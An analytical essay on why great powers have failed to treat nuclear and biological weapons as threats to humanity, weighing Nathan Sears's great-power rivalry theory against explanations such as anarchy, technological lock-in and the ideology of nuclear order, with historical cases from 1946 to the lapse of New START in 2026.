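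The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. The unequal numbers and the earlier halt to Soviet testing are the best evidence that concern for humanity led a nuclear power to make a sacrifice. But Gorbachev also gained something valuable, because the treaty removed American missiles in West Germany that could have hit Soviet targets within minutes. Both countries kept their long-range weapons, and the treaty didn't require them to destroy the warheads they took off the missiles.

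Gorbachev also had an economic reason to disarm. The Soviet economy was stagnating, and Western estimates put military spending at around 15 per cent of national output or more. But most of that money went on troops and conventional equipment. A government that only wanted to save money would have cut those first, and Gorbachev did announce large cuts to the army in 1988. The need to save money therefore explains the general retreat from military competition better than it explains the talk of abolishing nuclear weapons.

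Better relations alone were not enough to reduce nuclear arsenals. During the détente of the 1970s, the superpowers agreed limits on their missile launchers, but the world's stock of warheads kept growing. The end of the Cold War made a much larger difference. Most of the decline since 1986 came after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, when the anti-nuclear movement was already weak. The world total was still rising in the early 1980s, when the demonstrations were largest, so public fear was probably not the main cause of the cuts.

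By 1986 the American stockpile had fallen to about 23,000 warheads, about a quarter below its 1967 peak. This was largely because the armed forces were retiring older types, rather than because of fear of nuclear war or friendlier relations between the superpowers.

Fear probably helped to begin the cuts, because Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolition while their countries were still rivals. But the cuts were so large mainly because the rivalry ended, which let both governments give up weapons they no longer thought they needed. Each still kept enough to destroy the other. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Nobody knows how far the world's arsenals would have to shrink before a nuclear war no longer endangered civilization, but 12,000 warheads are presumably still far too many.

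### Arms control since New START expired

American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's sites under New START when the pandemic began in 2020, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* describes this as the first time since the 1970s that the two countries had no arms-control treaty, no informal understanding and no talks on a new agreement. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) is less definite that there was no informal understanding, and mentions a reported "handshake deal" to avoid drastic steps for six months. Even if that deal existed, it would have run out in August.

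Putin had offered to keep the treaty's numerical limits for the time being. According to Kommersant, the United States showed no interest because it didn't want to restrict its arsenal while China was enlarging its own. Washington wants China included in any new agreement, but China, which has just over 600 warheads, says the two larger powers must first make substantial cuts. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that Russia wants the British and French arsenals taken into account. France announced in March that it would build more warheads and stop publishing how many it has, which President Macron justified by saying that a country has to be feared if it wants to be free.

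The American, Chinese and Russian leaders held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their statement, reproduced in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". It also promises a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. As Gulf News' *No winners in nuclear war* points out, the leaders set no deadline or format and did not commit to a treaty.

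The formula fits either framing, since a leader may refuse to fight a nuclear war simply because his own country would lose everything. The declaration never mentions the survival of humankind, and it refers to "the benefit of all nations" only in a paragraph about refined petroleum. Xi Jinping repeated China's call for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. President Trump was franker about how difficult it is to give them up. Kang quotes him as saying, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them."

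Since 1946, the humanity-centred framing has clearly passed the test of voice. It has passed the test of belief only in part, because many people and several leaders accepted the danger but not the need to give up their own country's weapons. It passed the test of action in 1963 and, with help from other causes, in 1987. It came close to passing the test of sacrifice only under Gorbachev, and the 1987 treaty collapsed in 2019. South Africa is the only country to have built its own bombs and then dismantled them all, but it did so as the threats on its borders receded and apartheid was ending. By Sears's definition, the framing has failed overall, because none of these measures removed the remaining weapons from national control.

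## Great-power rivalry: Sears's explanation of the failure

Sears thought attempts to protect humanity fail when the great powers fear one another more than the common danger. He developed this explanation in his University of Toronto dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, which he defended in October 2022 (Lecavalier 2023). He died in a fire in Montreal five months later, before he could turn the dissertation into a book.

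In an earlier article, *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, Sears argued that war, military force and the balance of power are poor ways to protect anyone once people can destroy civilization. States should then have begun to treat humanity's survival as part of their own security, but most have kept preparing to fight one another. In his dissertation, Sears tries to explain why. The abstract, which appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists three case studies: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and artificial intelligence since 2014.

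### Why the great powers decide

Protecting a referent object requires someone with the authority to declare an emergency and someone able to carry out the emergency measures. A national government can do both for its own country. Sears points out that no world body can "speak" or "do security" for humanity, so the great powers together decide what happens. A committee of physicists can warn the world but cannot dismantle a warhead, and the United Nations Security Council cannot act against a permanent member that uses its veto.

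The great powers are therefore both the main securitizing actors on humanity's behalf and one another's enabling audience. Smaller states can act where they have control. Lewis-Jones gives the example of Mexico's role in the 1967 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean. But no country in that region had nuclear weapons, and Mexico could not impose a similar ban on the United States or the Soviet Union.

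Every great power has to agree, and a single refusal can start a rivalry. In the earlier example of two hostile countries with a thousand warheads each, both presidents might privately agree with the scientist. Each would still have to guess whether the other will disarm, because neither can see into the other's factories. A president who wrongly trusts the other leaves the nation defenceless. Both may therefore keep all their warheads even though they fear for humanity, and each may then take the other's arsenal as proof of bad intentions.

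In a separate paper, Sears proposed that a state is a great power only if its own capabilities could threaten humanity's existence, and found that the United States, Russia and China qualify today. No state met that standard in 1946, when the United States had about nine atomic bombs. His argument about that year therefore works only if "great power" has its ordinary meaning, a state with exceptional military and industrial strength.

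### Power, domestic politics and belief, 1942 to 1946

Sears names three conditions that influence which framing prevails among the great powers: the stability of the distribution of power, the power and interests of domestic securitizing actors, and political leaders' beliefs about threats.

The distribution of power is stable when governments do not expect their relative strength to change much. An agreement on restraint then confirms a ranking they already accept. When relative strength is shifting, a rising state does not want to give up its chance to catch up, and a leading state does not want to give up its lead. A long timetable makes an agreement harder to reach, because either side might be ahead if it broke down halfway.

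In 1945 power was shifting fast. The war had removed Germany and Japan as great powers and exhausted Britain. The United States produced perhaps half of the world's manufactured goods, and Soviet armies stood in the middle of Europe. The American atomic monopoly was especially unstable, because informed officials knew it would end, though their estimates of when ranged from about four to twenty years. That August, Stalin reportedly told the leaders of his atomic programme that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power. The American plans for control would then have required him to stop trying to restore it while the United States still had bombs.

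The upheaval seems to have made governments less able to agree on radical forms of control but also more willing to consider them, which fits the theory less well. The American government could propose international ownership of uranium mines in 1946 partly because the war had discredited older arrangements. No proposal as ambitious got a comparable hearing in the more settled decades that followed.

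Domestic securitizing actors matter because scientists, officers, legislators and officials compete to persuade decision-makers of their own view of a danger. Some have better access than others, and many have budgets or careers that depend on which view prevails. During the war, secrecy meant that the American atomic scientists could make their case to only a few people. Afterwards they could lobby in public, and they helped defeat a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 put a civilian commission in charge.

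The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped officials from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Congress passed it while Baruch was offering the United Nations a plan that depended on disclosure. Legislators had accepted the scientists' argument that the bomb was too important to leave to generals and concluded that American civilians should control it.

The Soviet Union had no such contest. Its physicists worked under the security chief Lavrentiy Beria and could not publish warnings or lobby a legislature. Stalin was the only audience that counted, so Soviet domestic politics is hard to separate from his beliefs.

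Those beliefs are about which danger is closest and who is behind it. Stalin distrusted foreign inspectors, and by mid-1946 Truman no longer thought concessions would work. Yet Roosevelt and Churchill had already chosen secrecy in September 1944, while the Soviet Union was still their ally against Germany. They seem to have acted on a rivalry they expected later.

By 1946 all three conditions favoured the state-centred framing, so Sears's theory fits the failure of international control. But this doesn't show which condition caused the failure. If Stalin would have refused any plan, as most historians think, his beliefs alone were enough to cause it. A steadier balance of power or a stronger scientists' lobby in Washington might then have changed only which country got the blame.

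### The ban on biological weapons

By contrast, the superpowers agreed to ban a whole class of weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited the use of germs in war, but *Can a 50-year-old treaty still keep the world safe* (2023) recounts that many countries built biological weapons and that Japan used them in China. During the Cold War the United States had a biological weapons programme at Fort Detrick, near Washington, and the Soviet Union had one too.

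In 1968 a toxic cloud from an American test of the nerve agent VX killed or injured 6,000 sheep. The use of Agent Orange and other herbicides in Vietnam also angered the public, and Congress pressed the Nixon administration to review its chemical and biological weapons. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defence. He said that such weapons might cause global epidemics and harm future generations, and that mankind already had too many means of destroying itself.

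Nixon made the promise without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Twenty years earlier, Oppenheimer and most of his fellow advisers had wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb in the same way, but Truman overruled them.

Britain proposed in 1968 that negotiators deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971, when it submitted a draft identical to the American one. Governments began signing the Convention in April 1972. France and China did not join until 1984, so the great-power consensus was at first mainly between the two superpowers and Britain.

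The Convention defines the banned materials by their purpose. E-International Relations' *The Threat of Biological Weapons* quotes Article I, which covers any biological agent whose kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective, or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine but may not grow the same bacteria to fill a bomb, so an inspector would have to judge what the laboratory's owners intended. Lilienthal's consultants had recommended international ownership of uranium plants in 1946 to avoid this difficulty. The Convention provided neither international ownership nor inspectors. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States each had a veto.

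The Soviet Union broke the agreement on a huge scale. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly worked on weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

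In *Nathan Sears*, an appreciation of Sears's work, Belfield (2023) asks whether the Convention should count as a success. The United States disposed of its weapons, but the Soviet programme became the largest in history and, in Belfield's account, the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. The danger to humanity may well have been greater ten years after the treaty than before it.

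### Concern for humanity or a cheap concession

Biological weapons had obvious military disadvantages. Infected soldiers may take days to fall ill, changes in the weather can ruin an attack, and a contagious disease can spread to the attacker's own people. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that people have long regarded these weapons as indiscriminate and uncontrollable.

The United States also had thousands of nuclear warheads to deter a biological attack. Nixon said, according to his speechwriter William Safire, that the country would answer any germ attack with nuclear weapons. He could give up biological weapons because he was relying on nuclear weapons, which also endangered humanity.

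Nixon's choice of which weapons to give up also looks calculated. The sheep had been exposed to a chemical weapon, and the herbicides used in Vietnam were chemicals too, but he kept the American stock of chemical weapons, promising only not to use lethal ones first. He renounced biological weapons, which the armed forces valued less. A general ban on biological weapons also suited the superpowers because it protected their privileged position, as non-proliferation did. Biological weapons are much cheaper than hydrogen bombs, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson warned the administration that weaker countries could use germs to threaten the United States.

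There are reasons to think the decision gave up something of military value. American trials at sea in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread germs effectively over very large areas, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some of the offensive programme. But unlike nerve gas, a contagious disease could spread around the world, so a president who cared mainly about humanity might also have started with biological weapons, and the choice therefore fits both explanations.

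Nixon's private remarks support the less flattering one, since he was contemptuous of the treaty on White House recordings from the spring of 1972. The American government's rejection of a draft inspection system in 2001 is stronger evidence, because inspections would have demanded more of the United States than the existing treaty did. The government argued that they would not catch determined cheats and would expose the secrets of its drug companies and its own defensive research. The objection had some merit, but it came from the state-centred framing, in which foreign inspectors are a risk to the nation.

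Enforcement of the Convention is still weak. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Global Threats of Biological Weapons and the West's Vulnerability* (2025) finds no meaningful mechanism for it. The United States has recently proposed using artificial intelligence to monitor compliance, but the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* warns that treaties against "weapons" can fall short when peaceful and hostile uses are hard to tell apart.

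The Convention is best understood as a real measure that required little sacrifice. It shows that governments can act on the humanity-centred framing when their own armed forces have little use for the weapon, but not that they can do so against a strong military interest.

Sears's theory explains the Soviet cheating better than it explains the treaty. Some Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too, so fear of the rival persisted despite an agreement meant to put humanity first. Domestic actors also mattered. The CIA kept a small quantity of shellfish toxin against Nixon's orders, but Senate investigators exposed this in 1975. The Soviet Union had no independent legislature or press to expose its own, far larger violation.

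### Testing the theory

Sears could have learned more from the Convention by comparing it with the negotiations over nuclear weapons that the same two governments were holding in the same years.

| | Atomic energy, 1946 | Biological weapons, 1969–72 | Nuclear weapons, 1969–72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of power | Shifting quickly | Close to parity | Close to parity |
| Domestic actors | Scientists for international control; army and much of Congress for secrecy | Active critics and fairly weak defenders | Powerful defenders in both countries |
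| Leaders' main belief | The rival cannot be trusted | The weapon adds little to national security | The arsenal is essential to national security |
| Result | No agreement | A ban without inspectors | Limits on missile launchers, but more warheads |

In May 1972, less than two months after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit missile launchers but left themselves free to add warheads. The distribution of power cannot explain why they banned biological weapons and kept nuclear ones, because it was the same in both negotiations. The weapons differed in how useful they were to the state and in how many powerful people wanted to keep them. Sears could include this difference under domestic interests or leaders' beliefs. But someone could have predicted the result from which weapon the armed forces valued more, without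 considering framing.

Belfield suggests another case from the same month, the treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. It originally allowed each superpower to defend only two sites, which left most of its citizens exposed to attack. The purpose was to assure each government that its missiles could still get through, so it would have less reason to build more. The great powers agreed to this extraordinary restraint on the basis of deterrence. Great powers can therefore reach consensus without the humanity-centred framing, even if that framing sometimes makes agreement easier.

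Three case studies also cannot separate the effects of three causes. If each condition can be favourable or unfavourable, there are eight combinations, and three cases cover at most three. One of Sears's cases, artificial intelligence, had not reached an outcome when he wrote. His dissertation also considers other issues more briefly. In Belfield's summary, the great powers recognized nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter as threats that required extraordinary action, but not climate change or the loss of biodiversity, among others.

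These additional cases help, but they raise the same difficulty as the Convention. Non-proliferation required the superpowers to give up very little. The agreement to protect the ozone layer, another partial success in Sears's survey, became easier as chemical companies developed substitutes for the gases that damaged it. How much states must give up to act is not one of his three conditions, but it might explain much of the pattern.

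The conditions also affect one another. When a rival grows stronger, the armed forces have a better case for funding and leaders become more suspicious. If the leaders respond by building weapons, the rival sees the balance of power shifting against it. In their study of what might start a biological arms race, Cross and Carus (2025) weigh technology against separate factors such as military usefulness and bureaucratic politics. Separating factors in this way would make Sears's theory easier to test, because "interests" and "beliefs" can each cover almost anything that happens inside a government.

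A more serious problem is how to tell which framing prevailed. Sears writes that macrosecuritization fails when fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the threat to humanity. Nobody can measure the two fears directly, so a historian may infer from the lack of a treaty that the state-centred framing prevailed. It would then be circular to explain the lack of a treaty by saying that this framing prevailed.

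Sears defines failure as states not responding in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger", but reducing a danger is much easier than neutralizing it. The 1963 test ban, for example, reduced the danger from fallout but left every warhead in place. An analyst who chooses between the two standards after looking at a case can call it either a success or a failure.

A state's actions can mislead, as China's small arsenal did, and so can its leader's public language. Nixon, for example, spoke of humanity while giving up a weapon he considered nearly useless. Researchers could reduce the circularity by classifying each government's framing only from documents written before the decision, preferably using coders who do not know how the case ended.

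### What would separate framing from power politics

The simplest rival explanation is that strong states compete regardless of appeals to humanity's survival. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, an article in the Belfer Center's *International Security*, describes competition between the great powers as "endemic" to the modern system of industrialized states. Deudney (2024) describes how a handful of great powers mobilized rapidly after the invention of the bomb, even though a nuclear war could destroy civilization. On the power-politics view, governments accept restraint when it requires little sacrifice or preserves an advantage, and afterwards describe it in moral terms.

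Sears gives rivalry so much importance that his theory often makes the same prediction as power politics. The two differ when power stays the same but the framing changes. Power politics then predicts that little will happen, whereas Sears's theory allows for a change in policy.

A change of leader can provide such a test. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests five months after taking office. The balance of power between the superpowers had barely changed, but the Soviet Union had a leader with different beliefs. This is some of the best evidence for Sears's explanation. However, Gorbachev had also inherited a weak economy, and American officials argued that the Soviets had little need to keep testing because they had just finished a series of tests.

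Private records would also help show whether appeals to humanity affected policy. A leader who talks about humanity on television may be trying to impress voters or foreign governments. If the same leader made the argument in a closed meeting and then chose an option that the military opposed, the argument probably affected the decision. A government keeping a promise it could safely have broken would be even stronger evidence. The Biological Weapons Convention gave both superpowers that opportunity, since neither could inspect the other. The United States mostly complied, but it saw little use for the weapons, so its compliance is weaker evidence of concern for humanity than giving up useful weapons would have been.

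The Hoover Institution (2025) warns that attackers might one day use differences in DNA to target particular people or groups with biological weapons, which would undermine one of Nixon's three reasons for abandoning them. If governments gave these weapons up only because nobody could aim them, some should then want them back. If a government still refused them, against the advice of its own armed forces and with no inspectors to catch it cheating, that would be much better evidence for the humanity-centred framing than anything that happened in 1972.

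## Other explanations: no common authority, distant danger and lock-in

Sears's theory does not easily explain the 1990s. If fear of a rival stops the great powers from protecting humanity, they should do more to protect it when that fear fades. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and for most of the following decade neither the United States nor Russia treated the other as a mortal enemy. Both retired thousands of warheads, but neither gave up nuclear weapons, and nor did Britain, France or China.

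Scholars have proposed four other explanations, most of them compatible with Sears's: the absence of a world authority, the assumption that humanity has unlimited time, the difficulty of abandoning an established technology, and a way of thinking that always leaves disarmament for the future. A good explanation has to cover both 1946, when the bomb was new, only a few existed and the rivalry was growing, and the period after 1991, when the bomb was a familiar part of national defence, the arsenals were huge and the rivalry had eased.

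### No authority above the states

International Relations scholars call the world of states an *anarchy*. Jebari and Adler (2025) explain in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that the term means no supreme authority can settle disputes or enforce law by coercion, not that the world is chaotic. A citizen can live without a gun because the police will usually deal with an armed neighbour, but no police force exists to protect a government that gives up its nuclear weapons. Buzan and Wæver's point that claims on behalf of humanity rarely find an audience reflects the same condition.

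If anarchy prevents disarmament, world government is the obvious remedy, and some theorists reached that conclusion early. James Burnham wrote in 1947 that the bomb would either destroy civilization or lead to a world empire with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. The historian Campbell Craig has traced how Hans Morgenthau, a leading *realist* (a theorist who expects states to put their own security and power first), came to think that only a world state could prevent nuclear war in the long run. Craig has since defended the idea himself.

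Daniel Deudney agrees that nuclear weapons make anarchy too dangerous, but doubts that putting them all under one government is the safest answer. In Jebari and Adler's summary, he would slow down and separate the means of destruction, so that nobody could use them without the consent of several independent authorities. Alexander Wendt expects a world state anyway, probably within about 200 years. He thinks nations want others to recognize them as equals at least as much as they want security, and that only a world state can guarantee this recognition.

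Anarchy explains much of the quarrel in 1946. Washington and Moscow argued over punishment, the veto and the order of steps because neither could rely on anyone to protect it if the other cheated. But the negotiators were trying to create such an authority, so explaining their failure by its absence is close to circular. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, points out that disarmament would be feasible under an international government strong enough to enforce it. States could therefore disarm, but they value their sovereignty more. He considers this a bigger puzzle for realists than they usually admit, because a state that put its security first should not tolerate an arrangement that will eventually lead to catastrophe.

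Anarchy is also a weak explanation because it hardly varies, while the behaviour of states does. No world government existed in 1972, when the superpowers banned biological weapons, or in 1987, when they agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. Britain and France both have nuclear weapons, and no higher authority could stop them from fighting, yet neither prepares for an attack by the other. Rendall observes that even the prospect of war seems to have disappeared within Western Europe and North America. Anarchy allows governments to fear one another, but other causes must explain which governments do.

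### The assumption of an open future

Anyone who says that humanity faces an existential threat implies that human history might end. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, argue that this idea clashes with the modern belief in an indefinite future, and with the system of sovereign states, which depends on that belief. Speakers who warn of humanity's end therefore challenge the states system as well as the weapon. Policy makers within that system tend instead to "eternalize" the threat, interpreting it as something humanity can live with indefinitely.

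States act as if they will last indefinitely. They borrow money that later generations will repay, and they ask soldiers to die for a country that will outlive them. An official who accepted that the system of states would probably end in nuclear war would have to doubt the value of much of this. Officials find it easier to assume that governments can manage nuclear weapons, as they manage other permanent problems.

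Uchaev and Kvartalnov find this tendency in the 1940s discussions of atomic control and in the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. Some episodes in the nuclear record fit their description. The Franck committee's fallback was for Americans to disperse their cities and live with a lasting risk of atomic attack. Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb until governments agreed on international control, but he set no deadline for that agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, which also removed the time limit from its distinction between five recognized nuclear powers and all other states. The extension is ambiguous evidence, because some members presumably hoped it would make the promise to disarm permanent too.

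Scholars can also treat nuclear weapons as permanent. Rendall criticizes Kenneth Waltz and Lawrence Freedman for treating the absence of nuclear war since 1945 as a sign that deterrence is reliable. He also quotes Andrew Kydd's remark that if a nuclear war "would be catastrophic but never happens, we are safe". That is true, but it leaves out the probability that such a war will never happen.

The main objection to this explanation is that governments often tell their citizens that the nation might perish, and citizens often believe them, so audiences can evidently accept that something they value has limited time. Uchaev and Kvartalnov could answer that a national emergency leaves the states system intact, while an emergency for all humanity calls it into question. If so, governments may be resisting the loss of sovereignty, and their beliefs about time would add little to the explanation.

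Eternalizing is also hard to distinguish from ordinary optimism. An official may expect deterrence to work for fifty years, and hope that somebody finds a better arrangement by then, without assuming that it will work forever. The best evidence of eternalizing would be private papers in which officials reject a control plan because they cannot accept that the states system might end.

### From a new technology to a locked-in one

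In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can still control a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Rabitz 2025, *A theory of international technology regulation*).

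*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations* that builds on Sears's work, applies this dilemma to the bomb. When the weapon was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's future and whether it called for extraordinary measures. Many scientists and politicians believed it did, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time the danger was widely accepted, governments had organized much of their defence around the bomb. This is *technological lock-in*, where the institutions and interests built around a technology make it hard to give up.

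Disarmament certainly required states to give up more as time passed. In 1946 the United States could have handed over its whole arsenal of about nine bombs. Scientists published the first detailed studies of *nuclear winter*, the cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities might cause, in 1983. By then there were more than 50,000 warheads, and NATO relied on nuclear weapons to defend Western Europe.

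Ignorance explains the early decisions less well, since the Franck committee and the opponents of the hydrogen bomb gave their warnings before the first test of each weapon. The disagreement was mainly about the remedy, and it doesn't explain much to say that governments took no extraordinary measures because they disagreed about the need for them.

Rabitz better explains the early stage. He argues that states struggle to agree on rules for a new technology because its effects are uncertain and a few states have most of the capacity to use it. Those states think mainly of the benefits, and the others mainly of the risks. As the technology spreads, agreement becomes easier, but lock-in then limits governments to small changes. Early rules can make this worse, because later negotiators add to them instead of starting again.

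His nuclear example is nuclear power, but his argument also applies to the bomb. In 1946 the United States owned every atomic bomb, so any rule would have either taken away its advantage or kept the Soviet Union behind. Governments did agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, but by then five countries had tested nuclear weapons. The treaty recognized all five as nuclear powers and committed them only to negotiate about disarmament.

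### A small chance every year

Lock-in lasts longer when the people who would bear the burden of change are not the ones who would benefit most from it. According to *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, if deterrence makes major wars rarer but far worse, people alive today enjoy most of the benefit, while much of the expected harm falls on other countries, other species and people not yet born.

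Rendall had earlier called deterrence a "front-loaded good", a term he took from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's work on fossil fuels. A nuclear-armed state immediately gets status and, supposedly, protection from conventional war, but a catastrophic nuclear war may come long after its present leaders are dead. Each generation could find deterrence worthwhile until that war happened.

If the yearly chance of a nuclear war is constant, the risk is much greater over a century than over a four-year presidential term. With a yearly chance of *p*, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4 per cent, over a presidential term and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, over a century.

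| Yearly chance | Over 4 years | Over 40 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 33.1% | 63.4% |
| 2% | 7.8% | 55.4% | 86.7% |

A president who expects to leave office in four years can reasonably bet that no nuclear war will happen before then. Serious disarmament would immediately cause disputes with allies, generals and legislators, and nobody could ever prove that it had prevented a war. The annual risk is also a problem for Wendt's argument, because at 1 per cent a year there would be an 87 per cent chance of a nuclear war during the two centuries in which he expects a world state to form.

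These percentages are illustrative, because nobody knows the real yearly chance of nuclear war. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) remark in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* that scholars have paid it little attention. Rendall says only that it is probably closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. The risk also varies from year to year, and was surely much higher during the Cuban missile crisis than in 1995. The past eighty years without a nuclear war do not settle the question, since even at a risk of 1 per cent a year, the world would have had about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for that long.

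The table also weakens the idea that each generation passes the risk to the next. At 1 per cent a year, an adult with forty years to live has a one in three chance of seeing a nuclear war, so even a selfish person would have good reason to worry. The risk falls mainly on later generations only if the yearly chance is much lower, perhaps 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a century of deterrence would have a better than 90 per cent chance of passing without a nuclear war, and it would be more reasonable to hope for a political solution before one occurred.

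Most people don't seem to be making this bet consciously. The psychologist Susan Fiske calculated that Americans in the 1980s in effect put their own chance of dying in a nuclear attack at about one in three. Rendall cites two online surveys from 2018 in which Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes at nearly 50 per cent, though some were probably thinking of terrorism. In Russian polls from 2015, 2016 and 2018, between 75 and 80 per cent of respondents agreed that a nuclear war with NATO would lead to human extinction.

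Yet few of them treat it as an urgent political issue. In a study of students at the University of New Hampshire in the 1980s, 44 per cent thought there was at least an even chance of nuclear war before 2000. More than half took part in other social and political causes, but only 12 per cent did anything related to the arms race. In 1986 Howard Schuman and his colleagues reported the reasons Americans gave for not naming nuclear war as the country's most important problem. The most common was that it was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were already problems. Others said they could do nothing about it. Americans still named inflation as the country's biggest problem in mid-2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine.

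These surveys support the claim that people postpone the problem, but not that they expect only their descendants to suffer. They also fit Sears's emphasis on rivalry. Americans who see a greater threat of nuclear attack are more likely to want to keep nuclear weapons, and Russians have long thought that the main danger of nuclear war comes from the United States. Polls about fear should be read with some caution, because asking the question may produce the worry. In one European survey, 80 per cent agreed at least partly that nuclear war frightened them, but 39 per cent also agreed at least partly that they had never seriously worried about it.

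### Disarmament as a distant vision

Factories and military careers are only part of what a state would have to give up. Walker (2020), in *On Nuclear Embeddedness and (Ir)Reversibility*, distinguishes *entrenchment*, which a government can still reverse, from *embeddedness*, a hardened form that strongly resists reversal. He identifies six changes that take a country from one to the other:

1. The state builds an industry to produce the weapons, and bases from which to operate them.
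2. The armed forces and diplomats make nuclear deterrence part of their plans and alliances.
3. Rivals respond with new weapons, which gives the state more reasons to keep its own.
4. The bomb becomes part of the national identity. Crowds in India and Pakistan celebrated their countries' tests in 1998.
5. The government develops a story that justifies the weapons, such as the French claim that the bomb guarantees France will never be invaded again. Officials who challenge it may lose their influence over nuclear policy.
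6. Other governments, especially the great powers, accept the arsenal as a settled fact.

South Africa had made seven warheads by Walker's count, but it had not gone through these changes when it dismantled them. He concludes that no fully fledged nuclear power has ever disarmed, though he reports that a workshop participant raised South Africa as an exception. Distinguishing fully fledged nuclear powers from others is useful, but it could become circular if scholars decided that any country that disarmed had never been fully fledged.

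Egeland (2021), in *The Ideology of Nuclear Order*, focuses on the beliefs that the nuclear powers and most of their allies share. He defines an ideology as the "imaginary maps" that people use to find their way in politics, and people may hold these beliefs sincerely. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, American security experts settled on a middle course between an uncontrolled arms race and the supposedly impractical extremes of abolition and world government. They favoured careful deterrence, modest arms control and promises to protect allies. Abolition remained a long-term "vision".

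In Egeland's account, this vision helps to keep the weapons in place. The nuclear powers can say that they share the goal of abolition, ask other countries to be patient, and reject any large step towards it as a danger to stability. In United Nations debates in 2014 and 2015, American, French, Chinese and Australian diplomats described their own gradual approach as practical or realistic, while the Russians called a ban "a very dangerous illusion". Yet Egeland finds that after half a century, governments have not completed any of the steps in the gradual approach, which include a comprehensive test ban and an end to the production of bomb material.

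He regards the four American statesmen who called for a nuclear-free world in 2007 as perhaps the most prominent spokesmen for this ideology. In 2010 the same four published "How to Protect Our Nuclear Deterrent" in *The Wall Street Journal*. They could have argued that a disarming country needs reliable weapons until the last one is gone, but a country that never disarmed could use the same argument.

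Vaughan (2024), in *Post-nuclear worldmaking and counter-hegemony*, finds a similar gap among scholars, who have seldom seriously considered what a disarmed world would or should look like. Voters who have never heard how such a world would deal with a state that cheated have some reason to prefer the arrangement they know.

The ideological explanation is difficult to test. If rejecting abolition and endorsing it as a long-term goal both express the ideology, almost no government statement could count against the explanation. Actions would be better evidence. For example, Egeland's theory would be hard to defend if a nuclear power set a date for abolition and began closing its weapons plants. Egeland may also be mistaking an interest for a belief. Australia relies on American nuclear protection, so its diplomats had a straightforward reason to oppose a ban, whether or not they held the ideology.

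Reagan and Gorbachev are a partial counterexample to Egeland's account, since they discussed abolition in 1986, about twenty years after the ideology took hold. But their conversation alarmed American military leaders and allied governments, which had officially favoured disarmament for years, and this alarm fits the account well.

### What kept the weapons after 1991

Each explanation does better with one of the two periods than with the other:

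| | Failure of control in 1946 | Survival of the arsenals after 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| No common authority | Strong: nobody could protect either side from cheating | Moderate: governments feared that rivalry might return |
| Open future | Weak: many leaders spoke openly of the end of civilization | Moderate: the danger seemed manageable |
| Lock-in and distant danger | Weak: there were few bombs to give up, and the danger seemed close | Strong: institutions were large and public pressure was low |
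| Ideology of nuclear order | Very weak: it developed about fifteen years later | Strong: officials seldom considered abolition a practical option |

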